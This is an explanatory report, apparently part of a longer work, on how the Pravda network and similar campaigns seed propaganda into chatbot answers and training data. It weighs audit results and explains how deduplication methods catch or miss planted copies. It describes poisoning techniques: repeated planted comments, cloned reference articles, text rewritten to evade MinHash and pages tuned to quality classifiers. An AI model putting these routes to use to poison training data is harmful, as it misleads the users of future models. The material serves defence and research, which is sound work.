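The files are good evidence of the agency's aims but weak evidence of its results. An outsider can't retrain six commercial models every month, so "train" may only mean getting articles into the pages that chatbots retrieve. Contractors also have reason to exaggerate. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Kremlin campaigns often inflate their influence to justify their budgets.

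Cloning Wikipedia could still put altered text into training data. If a cloned article differs from the trusted original by only a few sentences, a deduplication program that keeps an arbitrary copy might keep the clone.

### What the audits measured

Researchers have tried to measure the effect by asking chatbots about false or contested stories. Their results range from 5% to about 70%, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

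NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. Four days after publishing the audit, NewsGuard (2025) announced a service to protect AI companies' models from such claims, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and reported a separate audit from April 2025. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers attributed the citations mainly to data voids, topics on which reliable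 sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else is available.

In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked at citations of Russian state and pro-Kremlin media more broadly, asking 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. In NDR's smaller audit, chatbots cited the Pravda network in response to two of 30 queries.

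The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The index, a non-profit, deliberately based its questions on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. It analysed 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
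|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the network | Repeated the story | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, from broad to very narrow | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | The same 13 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 questions, from neutral to manipulative | Cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media | 18% |
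| NDR | 30 queries | Cited a Pravda site | 7% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested claims in known data voids | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Global Disinformation Index | The same claims | Presented the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

### How the choice of questions changes the rate

In the data from *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, how often chatbots cited Pravda sites depended heavily on the questions. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these cited a Pravda site. Five questions came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the 160 answers (9%) cited one. Another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers (12.5%) cited a Pravda site. All 20 came from Copilot, which gave 40 of those answers. The same audit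 could have reported a rate of zero by asking only about the well-known claims, or 50% by asking only Copilot about the obscure stories.

Odessa Journal reports that in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, chatbots cited Russian sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about 25% of answers to manipulatively worded ones. The overall rate of 18% therefore depends on how many questions of each type the researchers asked.

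The Global Disinformation Index also counted cautious answers as repeating a claim. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it found no independent confirmation. One of Mistral's answers simply said yes. Both answers repeat the claim, but only Mistral's would mislead most readers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20% of its own.

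The effective sample sizes are smaller than the answer counts, because repeating a question adds little new information. The 34 Pravda citations in the 416-answer audit came from only five questions. Even if NDR's 30 queries were a random sample of some larger set, its two citations would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%.

Rates can also change after a story becomes known. In an informal retest, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the stories NewsGuard had tested as false and linked to fact-checkers. By then, the chatbots could find reliable pages about those stories.

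No audit used a representative sample of what people ask, so none gives the rate for ordinary use. AI companies have the records needed to estimate it.

### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tried to work out how many affected answers reach people in the EU. Its calculation multiplies four quantities:

affected answers = news visits × Ukraine's share of news interest × prompts per visit × 18%

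The project estimated visits from a survey of how many people use chatbots for news, and interest in Ukraine from Google Trends. It took the number of prompts per visit from a separate study and the 18% from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit. The resulting estimate is 504,060 answers a month.

The project calls this a conservative baseline, partly because it assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news does so only once a month. But other assumptions could make the figure too high. Google Trends gives relative scores, so Ukraine's share depends on which other topics the project compared it with. The 18% also includes answers to manipulative questions. Using a rate of 10%, close to the rate for neutral questions, would reduce the total to about 280,000.

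An answer also counts as "Russian-influenced" if it cites a Russian source to debunk it. The estimate therefore measures how often people see such sources, and is a poor measure of how often chatbots mislead them.

### Search results or weights

None of these audits isolates what the models learned in training. Those that counted citations measured retrieval. The chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* could answer with or without searching, and both models in the Global Disinformation Index's study used the web. NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating "retrieved data", but its overall rate doesn't show where each false answer came from.

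The lack of a citation doesn't prove that an answer came from the model's weights. In an audit of 416 answers, Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other pages or guessed. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so counting citations can miss retrieval.

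Dates can sometimes show whether a model got a claim from its training data or from a search. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye in July 2026, and Mistral described it as true "as of August 2026". With so little time between the two, the model almost certainly got the claim from a search.

In another test, the Global Disinformation Index compared Claude's answers with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect. Other pages may have carried the same claims, in which case blocking known propaganda sites would not remove the claims from the search results.

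The most direct approach is to ask each question twice, with search on and off. If the false answer appears only with search on, retrieval is the likely cause. If it remains with search off, the model may have learned it, or it may tend to agree with any plausible claim. Testers can check for that tendency by adding equally plausible false claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts those as often as the propaganda claims, its answers are not evidence of poisoning.

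DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to testing the weights. The lab gave the first sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open Meta model with no post-training, and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

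The same test failed on a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also failed on Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites whose articles load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. Being in a public archive therefore doesn't guarantee that text gets into a model, and a campaign's success can depend on how its website is built.

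DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The RT result shows that state propaganda can enter a model's weights, though the model may have learned only the wording and not the claim. RT is also a large outlet whose articles other sites copy, so its success is weak evidence that an obscure network could do the same.

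### Flooding and data voids

The case that flooding already affects models rests on the RT result and on the Pravda network's growing presence in training sources. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A 2025 DFRLab investigation also found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites, so the network's claims can enter training data indirectly.

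*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that if the network had changed models broadly, they should have cited its sites on many kinds of question. They cited them on only a few narrow ones, which the paper takes as evidence for data voids. This argument is strong for retrieval but weaker for training, because a model can absorb a claim without citing its source.

The researchers also doubt that the network targets voids on purpose, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes everything will fill some voids without targeting them, and a made-up event starts out as a void because reliable outlets rarely report on something that didn't happen. Riddle argues that the data-void findings are compatible with NewsGuard's because propaganda does best on obscure subjects until they attract wider attention. Lawfare similarly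 describes false stories that saturate fringe sites and then reach the AI systems that summarise them.

Some gaps between a model's answers in different languages exist without any campaign. Centrum.cz describes an audit in which the Chinese model DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war accurately in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its answers in Russian. Russian-language text contains a lot of state media whether or not the Pravda network copies it.

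Data voids matter in training as well as in search, since a few false pages can dominate a subject that nobody else has covered. DFRLab predicts that the archived Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This prediction seems too confident for well-covered subjects. Even if a single crawl of about two billion pages included all 40,000 of them, they would make up 0.002% of it before filtering, and many of them repeat one another. But the few copies that survive filtering might be the only pages a model sees about a village that Russia never captured.

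## Removing exact and near-identical copies

If only one copy of a text reaches the finished corpus, its multiplier in the training loss is 1, however many times someone posted it. That makes deduplication the most direct defence against amplification. Pipelines usually start with the strictest test, which needs the least compute. They remove exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Some other pipelines also check single paragraphs, a step that fits between the first two.

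### Hashing whole documents

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. To remove exact copies, a program computes a code for every document, sorts the codes and keeps one document from each group that shares a code. For the 38.7 billion web documents that reached this step in Olmo 3, 16-byte codes would take about 620 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the text.

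Different documents occasionally get the same code by chance. Among 38.7 billion different documents, 8-byte codes would produce about 40 such pairs on average, and 16-byte codes almost certainly none. *Merlin* (Schelpe, 2026) describes a commercial program that removes this risk by comparing the texts themselves whenever two codes match.

Hashing misses near-identical copies because changing a single character produces a completely different code. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a news story that differed only in their opening, "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one and "(AP)" in the other. Hashing treats them as unrelated. It would also miss the Pravda network's repeated articles if each site's name ended up in the extracted text.

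### Bloom filters on paragraphs

A Bloom filter is a compact record of what a program has already read. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each paragraph, several hash functions each pick a position in the row. If any of the bits at those positions is still 0, the paragraph is new, and the program sets them all to 1. If they are all 1 already, the program treats the paragraph as a repeat and deletes it.

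A Bloom filter never misses an identical paragraph, but it sometimes deletes a new one because other paragraphs have already set all the same bits by coincidence. With 10 bits per paragraph and seven hash functions, this happens to about 0.8% of new paragraphs once the filter holds as many as its designer planned for. If it holds twice that many, the error rate rises to about 14%, so a developer has to estimate the number of paragraphs in advance.

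This is the first step that could catch the planted comments described earlier, which repeat the same 38 words under 250 unrelated articles. It works only if text extraction puts each comment in its own paragraph and every copy has the same wording. The makers of C4 had removed repeated paragraphs, but the 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times, presumably because the text around it varied.

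*LSHBloom* (2024) compared several deduplication methods and found that the paragraph filter used for Dolma, an earlier corpus from the makers of Olmo 3, caught fewer than 40% of duplicate documents. The documents it flagged were duplicates about as often as those flagged by MinHash, the standard method for finding near-copies.

### MinHash on two short sentences

MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing them directly. Take these two sentences:

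- The old bridge opened to traffic in 1913.
- The old bridge opened to traffic in 1931.

The program first cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. Real pipelines often use five words per shingle, but three are enough here. Each sentence has six shingles. The first five are the same in both, and the last is different, so there are seven distinct shingles in all. The Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct ones:

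J = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

Computing J for every pair in a corpus of billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle a number, and the program keeps the lowest number in each document. It repeats this with other hash functions to build the signature. The table uses four functions and made-up numbers.

| Shingle | Appears in | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
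|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old bridge | both | 52 | 29 | 67 | 83 |
| old bridge opened | both | 17 | 76 | 35 | 56 |
| bridge opened to | both | 88 | 41 | 22 | 95 |
| opened to traffic | both | 34 | 93 | 90 | 14 |
| to traffic in | both | 71 | 58 | 48 | 39 |
| traffic in 1913 | first only | 63 | 84 | 74 | 27 |
| traffic in 1931 | second only | 45 | 12 | 81 | 61 |
| **Lowest in the first sentence** | | **17** | **29** | **22** | **14** |
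| **Lowest in the second sentence** | | **17** | **12** | **22** | **14** |

The signatures agree in three of four places, so the estimate of J is 0.75. This works because each of the seven shingles is equally likely to get the lowest number. The two sentences have the same minimum exactly when they share that shingle, which has a probability of 5/7.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the program splits each signature into bands and uses sorting to find documents that match on a whole band. With two bands of two numbers each, the sentences differ in the first band (17, 29 against 17, 12) but match in the second (22, 14 in both). One matching band is enough for the program to mark them as likely copies.

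The chance of a match follows from J. If a band contains r numbers, two documents agree on all of them with probability J^r and disagree somewhere with probability 1 − J^r. If there are b bands, they disagree on every one with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The chance that the program finds the pair is therefore:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

For the two sentences, with r = 2 and b = 2, this is 76%.

### Setting the threshold

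FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes using five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8, to target documents that are at least 75% similar. The table compares this layout with two other arrangements of the same 112 numbers and with a signature of 9,000 numbers.

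| Jaccard similarity | 28 bands of 4 | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 7 bands of 16 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 5% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 21% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.7 | over 99% | 56% | 2% | 30% |
| 0.75 | over 99% | 77% | 7% | 76% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 76% | over 99% |

The test becomes stricter with more numbers per band and more lenient with more bands. Using more of both makes the cut-off sharper. The largest layout catches about as many pairs as FineWeb's at a similarity of 0.75, but more above that level and fewer below it. It also requires about 80 times as many hashes per document as FineWeb's, and Penedo and colleagues judged that using less computing and storage was worth the extra errors near the threshold.

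Lee and colleagues used the 9,000-hash layout, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) adopted the same number of hashes for another large web corpus. That paper describes its layout as 20 buckets of 450 hashes. This must be a mistake, because bands that long would catch only a fifth of pairs with a similarity of 0.99. A pipeline's settings are therefore worth checking against the formula.

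A similarity of 0.75 allows few changes, because changing one word alters every shingle that contains it. If a share q of a long document's words changes at random, a five-word shingle survives with probability s = (1 − q)^5, and the Jaccard similarity is about s/(2 − s). Changing 3% of the words lowers the similarity to 0.75. Changing 5% lowers it to 0.63, and FineWeb's settings would find 30% of such pairs. Changing 10% lowers it to 0.42, and they would find about 1%. Yet as an earlier section showed, a near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced can still add more than half as much to a model's memory as an exact copy.

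Longer shingles make matching even stricter. With 13-word shingles, changing just over 1% of the words is enough to lower the similarity to 0.75.

A lower threshold would close some of this gap, but it could also delete useful text. Many of C4's near-copies are filled-in templates, such as advertisements for flights on different routes, and losing most of those does little harm. But the Wikipedia articles on French communes also share a template, and a lower threshold could delete thousands of them, along with the facts that only they contain. To limit such mistakes, some pipelines check documents more closely after finding a matching band. Lee and colleagues compared each candidate pair in full and counted it as a match only if both the Jaccard similarity and a measure based on the number of edits were above 0.8. Ettinger and colleagues also computed the true similarity of pairs within each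 group.

### Copy chains, memory and the copy that stays

After a pipeline finds matching pairs of documents, it has to group them. Penedo and colleagues grouped documents linked by a chain of matches and kept one document at random from each group. For example, if A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and B don't match each other.

Chains help against large campaigns. In a group of 1,000 documents that are all 50% similar to one another, each would match about 53 others on average under FineWeb's settings, so chains would probably link nearly all of them. In a group of ten, each would match 0.5 others on average, and most would escape removal. But common boilerplate can also link huge numbers of unrelated pages. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) avoids building chains for that reason, and because large chains use a lot of memory.

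Memory is often the tightest constraint. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that a standard MinHash program ran out of memory on a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues tested a conventional index that used about 6.5 kilobytes per document and exceeded their limit of 900 gibibytes at 174 million documents. At that rate, the 12.8 billion documents that reached this step in Olmo 3 would need about 83 terabytes. PUFFER, their open-source program, keeps sorted lists on disk and uses 128 bytes per document, or about 1.6 terabytes for the same collection. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, excluding the time to compute the signatures.

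Bloom filters are another way to save memory. *LSHBloom* stores MinHash bands in them and finds almost the same duplicates as a conventional index. However, Yang and colleagues found that LSHBloom deleted more and more unique documents once the corpus outgrew the planned size.

Ettinger and colleagues split the corpus into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each separately, so copies in different parts were never compared. If documents were assigned to parts at random, about 31 of a group of 100 near-copies would remain. A later step that removes repeated passages would cut some of the text these copies share, but a defender shouldn't assume that only one copy from each group remains in the corpus.

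It also matters which copy is kept, because a cloned reference article with a few altered sentences could displace the original. FineWeb chooses at random, so the clone has an even chance. Olmo 3's deduplication kept the copy with the latest crawl date, which favours a clone made after the original. PUFFER checks each new batch of data against earlier ones and rejects the newer copy, which protects the original as long as the trusted source goes in first. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text comes from a separate snapshot, so its data would still include the original article, but most web pages have no such backup.

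The choice is hard to undo. If a source turns out to be bad, PUFFER can remove it from its index, which took from 2 milliseconds to about 6 minutes in tests on ten billion entries. Removal stops the source from blocking future documents, but it doesn't restore those already rejected as copies of it. If the clone went in first, removing it leaves the corpus with neither version until the developer reprocesses the affected batches.

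### Suffix arrays for repeated passages

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a passage that recurs in documents with little else in common. Suffix arrays can find these passages. A program joins the whole corpus into one long text and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the short text "the bridge opened the bridge closed", the list is:

1. bridge closed
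2. bridge opened the bridge closed
3. closed
4. opened the bridge closed
5. the bridge closed
6. the bridge opened the bridge closed

Repeated passages end up next to each other, like entries 5 and 6, which both start with "the bridge". The program can therefore find every repeat by comparing neighbours instead of every pair of positions.

Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common in ordinary writing. They found no false alarms among the 25-token matches they read, and doubled that length for safety. The method marked 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews as part of a repeated passage.

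Suffix-array matching complements MinHash. Of the C4 documents that MinHash removed, 77% also contained a repeated passage of 50 tokens. The other 23% did not. This can happen when documents share a template but have a different name or date every few words. Conversely, suffix arrays found a repeated sentence about weddings.

Memory is again the main constraint. Lee and colleagues took just under 12 hours to build the array for C4's 350 gigabytes of text on a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory. The array took up 1.5 terabytes. Their program needs the whole text in memory, which would be impossible for a corpus like Olmo 3's, with 36.5 terabytes of web text even after cleaning. Ettinger and colleagues therefore split the corpus into 57 parts for this step too. They removed 14% of the remaining text, keeping at least one copy of each passage. Their version also deletes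 short stretches between two repeated passages, so a changed word in the middle of a long copy is deleted along with the text around it.

This step removes planted comments only if the minimum length is low enough. The test comments described earlier averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, which is the minimum Lee and colleagues chose. Olmo 3's minimum was 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, so identical comments of average length would not be removed. Lowering the minimum would catch them, but it would also remove more quotations, legal phrases and standard captions. A developer who can separate comments from articles could use a lower minimum for the comments alone.

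Deduplication can also remove useful context. Lee and colleagues point out that statements about who wrote or published a text often recur across documents, so deduplication may delete the attribution and leave the content. That would make it harder for a model to learn which sources disagree.

### What cleaning achieved and what it left behind

Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 that removing copies greatly reduces memorisation. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on two cleaned versions, then had each model generate 100,000 samples without a prompt. They measured how much of the output was copied from the training data in runs of at least 50 tokens.

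| Training data | Copied output after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies removed with MinHash | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed with suffix arrays | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Models trained on the smaller, cleaned corpora predicted other text as well as models trained on the originals, and sometimes better. Deduplicating C4 with MinHash used 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the researchers' estimate for training one of these models.

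Deduplication didn't solve the problem completely. Lee and colleagues found that even the models trained on deduplicated data, when given the start of a text, continued it word for word more often if the text had copies in the original C4 than if it was unique. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that deduplication helped with moderately repeated strings but not with those repeated more than about 100 times. Every definition of a copy misses some cases, and the more often a string is repeated, the more likely it is that some of its copies will be missed.

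Many copies can remain after deduplication. SlimPajama's makers ran MinHash across all of its sources at once, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, because cleaning each source separately would have missed copies shared between them. Shilov and colleagues still found thousands of exact copies and near-copies of each heavily repeated passage they looked up there. MinHash had compared only whole documents, so it missed passages repeated inside otherwise different pages.

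*What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment that measured how a model is affected by the text that remains after exact copies are removed. Liu and co-authors trained a model, listed texts that it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy of those texts from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted texts. When the researchers instead deleted every training sequence that shared even a short run of tokens with a listed text, the figure fell to about 1%.

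Near-copies explain many but not all of these completions, since some texts, such as "Part I, Part II, Part III", are easy to continue without having seen them. For a defender, the experiment means that deleting a known planted text by exact match and retraining may not remove it from the model, and that a model's ability to complete a text doesn't prove the cleaning failed.

### Why FineWeb cleaned each crawl separately

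When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they tested whether a corpus works best with only one copy of each document. They started with the newest of the 96 crawls and worked backwards, removing every document that matched one they had already kept. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls and reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of the result did little better than one trained on the data with all its copies.

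Global deduplication kept about 31 billion tokens from one 2013 crawl and removed 460 billion. Cleaning the removed text on its own left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on these performed better than one trained on the text that deduplication had kept, which contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

Global deduplication removes repetition that had been giving better pages more weight. Good pages tend to stay online and so turn up in many crawls, while a lot of junk appears once. Suppose a useful page is in all 96 crawls, and each crawl also contains one junk page that never appears again. If each crawl is deduplicated separately, the useful page makes up half of the 192 documents, but if all the crawls are deduplicated together, it is one document in 97.

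Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a much better model, which matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried lighter forms of global deduplication on the separately deduplicated crawls, and all of them made the model worse.

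| Extra step across all crawls | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Keep one document per web address | 71.5% |
| Keep one copy of each line | 77.8% |
| Keep one copy of each run of three lines | 80.9% |
| Keep one copy of each line of ten or more words, and drop very short documents | 85% |

These tests measured performance on standard benchmarks, not resistance to poisoning. A planted page that stays online through all 96 crawls would appear 96 times in a corpus cleaned this way, even if the attacker posted it only once.

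The tests may also have understated the harm from repetition. The models trained on only 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%, so a document with 100 copies would have appeared fewer than two times on average. Penedo and colleagues showed in a simulation that nearly every document in a small enough sample looks unique, even if the full dataset contains each one 100 times. To measure the effect of 96 copies, a developer has to train on enough of the corpus to include them.

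### Lowering weights instead of deleting

SoftDedup, the graded weighting method mentioned in the first section, keeps every document but gives common ones less weight. It estimates how common a document is from how often its short word sequences occur in the corpus. This avoids a sharp threshold, where a document with a similarity of 0.74 can be kept while one with 0.76 is deleted. It also keeps the few unique sentences in a page that is otherwise a copy.

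How well soft weights protect against amplification depends on how quickly each copy's weight falls as the number of copies grows. If a text has R copies and each gets a weight of 1/R, their combined weight is 1, the same as after ordinary deduplication. If the weight falls more slowly, extra copies still increase the text's influence. The bridge example has nine documents that give 1913 and 100 copies of one that gives 1931. With a weight of 1/√R (an illustration, not SoftDedup's formula), each copy would have a weight of 0.1, for a total of 10. The best prediction would then give 1931 a probability of 10/19, or 53%, compared with 92% without deduplication and 10% with a single copy. A developer who uses soft weights should check the combined weight of a large group of copies, since it can be large even when each copy's weight is small.

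### How current pipelines bring repetition back

Recent open pipelines first find copies as thoroughly as they can, then decide how often to train on each remaining text. FineWeb's method combined these two decisions.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, built a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages. They removed near-copies across all crawls but recorded the size of each group of copies. To decide which documents to repeat, they checked how often their quality filters rejected documents from groups of each size. In French, the rejection rate was high for documents with no copies, lower for those with a moderate number, and high again for the most copied ones. Most other languages they checked had a similar pattern, though the range with the lowest rejection rates shifted with the size of the corpus. They repeated documents from that range ten times, included documents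 only once if their group size had an above-average rejection rate, and repeated the rest an intermediate number of times. This improved the models in most cases.

An earlier scheme, which the same paper attributes to Tang and colleagues (2024), gave the most weight to the most copied text. It repeated documents with 2 to 5 copies three times and those with over 1,000 copies ten times. This is riskier than the FineWeb2 scheme because an attacker who posts more copies always gets more weight. The FineWeb2 scheme doesn't give extra weight to the most copied text, though it can still raise the weight of a planted page with a moderate number of copies.

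*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a dataset of European Portuguese, falls between the two. Its weights rise in proportion to the size of the group, but it caps them for very large groups, which it treats as signs of spam or boilerplate. The dataset stores the weights alongside the text, so each developer can decide whether to use them. Its software can also keep every copy and label it with its group.

Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they chose to discard that information for Olmo 3. They built an open tool, Duplodocus, that runs across many machines and removes exact copies and near-copies. The pipeline then repeats documents based on their quality scores, up to a limit of seven that the team set by experiment. They found that when they had more text than they needed, repeating the top 5% and taking single copies of other good documents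 worked better than taking more good documents once each.

Posting a page 500 times gives it no extra weight if all 500 copies end up in the same group. But an attacker can still target the quality score. The classifier was trained on examples that included chatbot answers and plain-language explanations, so it gives higher scores to text that resembles them, whether or not the content is true.

Even so, seven or ten is a small multiplier compared with the hundreds or thousands of copies an attacker might post. Any of these schemes would sharply limit the amplification of a page that the pipeline detects as a copy. The larger danger comes from copies it doesn't detect, such as a short comment repeated under different articles. Deduplication leaves every copy of the comment in place, and the pipeline then repeats the comment along with any of those articles that score well.

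### When a high count is a warning

The number of copies alone can't tell a valued text from a planted one. Where and when the copies appeared says more.

| Pattern of copies | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same address in crawls over many years | A page that people kept online, often of better quality |
| Many unrelated sites over many years | A text that people chose to reuse, such as a licence, a poem or a speech |
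| Very large groups that differ only in names, dates or products | A template or search spam |
| Many news sites within a day or two, credited to the same agency | Ordinary syndication |
| Many unrelated pages within one or two crawls, mostly in comments | Possibly a campaign |
| Many sites that share an owner or a server | One source, whatever the number of sites |

None of these signs is conclusive, because a popular joke can spread through comment sections in a week and a patient attacker can leave a page online for years. They can still help a reviewer decide which groups to read first, but only if the pipeline records each copy's address, crawl date and position on the page before deleting it. The group size that FineWeb2 stores is not enough, because it would be the same for 500 copies from one campaign as for 500 from independent readers.

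The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. If a developer gives a widely reused speech a weight of 1 when it should have a weight of 5, the model will probably learn it slightly less well. Giving a planted claim a weight of 10 because it looked popular helps the attacker by increasing the claim's influence on the model. It is therefore safer to use a high count as a reason to lower a text's weight or review it, and to raise the weight only when the copies come from clearly independent sources.

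## Finding reworded copies and limiting the weight of one source

Deduplication by shared wording fails once a language model has rewritten the text. Metales and colleagues copied 200 news articles in two ways. They edited each article the way newspapers edit agency stories, dropping the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%. They also had a language model rewrite each article while keeping every fact, name and number. A MinHash detector linked 92% of the edited copies to their originals, but none of the rewrites by phi4, Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The median Jaccard similarity between an original and its phi4 rewrite was 0.04, and the detector's threshold was 0.6, so a slightly looser threshold wouldn't have helped.

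A defender can look for signs of copying other than wording, or limit how much any one source contributes so that missed copies do less harm.

### How much news is copied

Ordinary news contains a lot of copying, which makes planted copies harder to pick out. Metales and colleagues ran their detector on 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. The detector matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of the collection and would have left out many copies. Most of the 12,243 chains of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved between 11 and 50.

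The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs.

| Why the two articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both ran the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner | 40 |
| One licensed the other's content, or both licensed a third party's | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

All 27 false matches came from boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of real matches from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven real matches. An AI assistant drafted the labels for which matches were real, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time.

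News agencies and newspaper groups produce thousands of copy chains, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack. It is better evidence that a claim in a dozen newspapers may come from one report.

### Comparing texts by meaning

Semantic deduplication compares documents' embeddings instead of their wording. The standard method comes from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, and has four steps:

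1. Embed every document with an existing model.
2. Sort the embeddings into thousands of clusters.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates, and keep one document from each group.

Clustering makes this practical. For a collection of 440 million images, it cut the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion, and the whole process took about 1% of the computing time needed to train a model on the collection. However, the method never compares two copies that fall into different clusters.

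Abbas and colleagues trained a model on 80% of the documents in C4 and matched the performance of a model trained on the 96% that MinHash kept. Many of the documents they removed were templates with a place or name changed, or nearly interchangeable advertisements for Nike shoes.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) removed semantic duplicates, then clustered the remaining documents again and discarded the most typical ones, those closest to the centre of each cluster. Selecting a quarter of the documents this way let a model with 6.7 billion weights reach the same loss in 20% fewer training steps. Discarding typical documents might also thin out a large campaign that forms its own cluster, though nobody has tested that.

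Semantic deduplication now runs on very large corpora. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied it to 7.97 billion web documents that had already been through MinHash, and it removed another 19.4%. The largest groups of near-identical pages held hundreds of thousands each, such as tax calculators that differed only in the jurisdiction. Models with 3 billion weights did worse when the team skipped this step. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used MinHash and SemDeDup on a smaller set of manufacturing pages drawn from FineWeb, and together they removed about 80% of it. Many of the removed pages were probably repeats that FineWeb had kept because it deduplicated each crawl separately.

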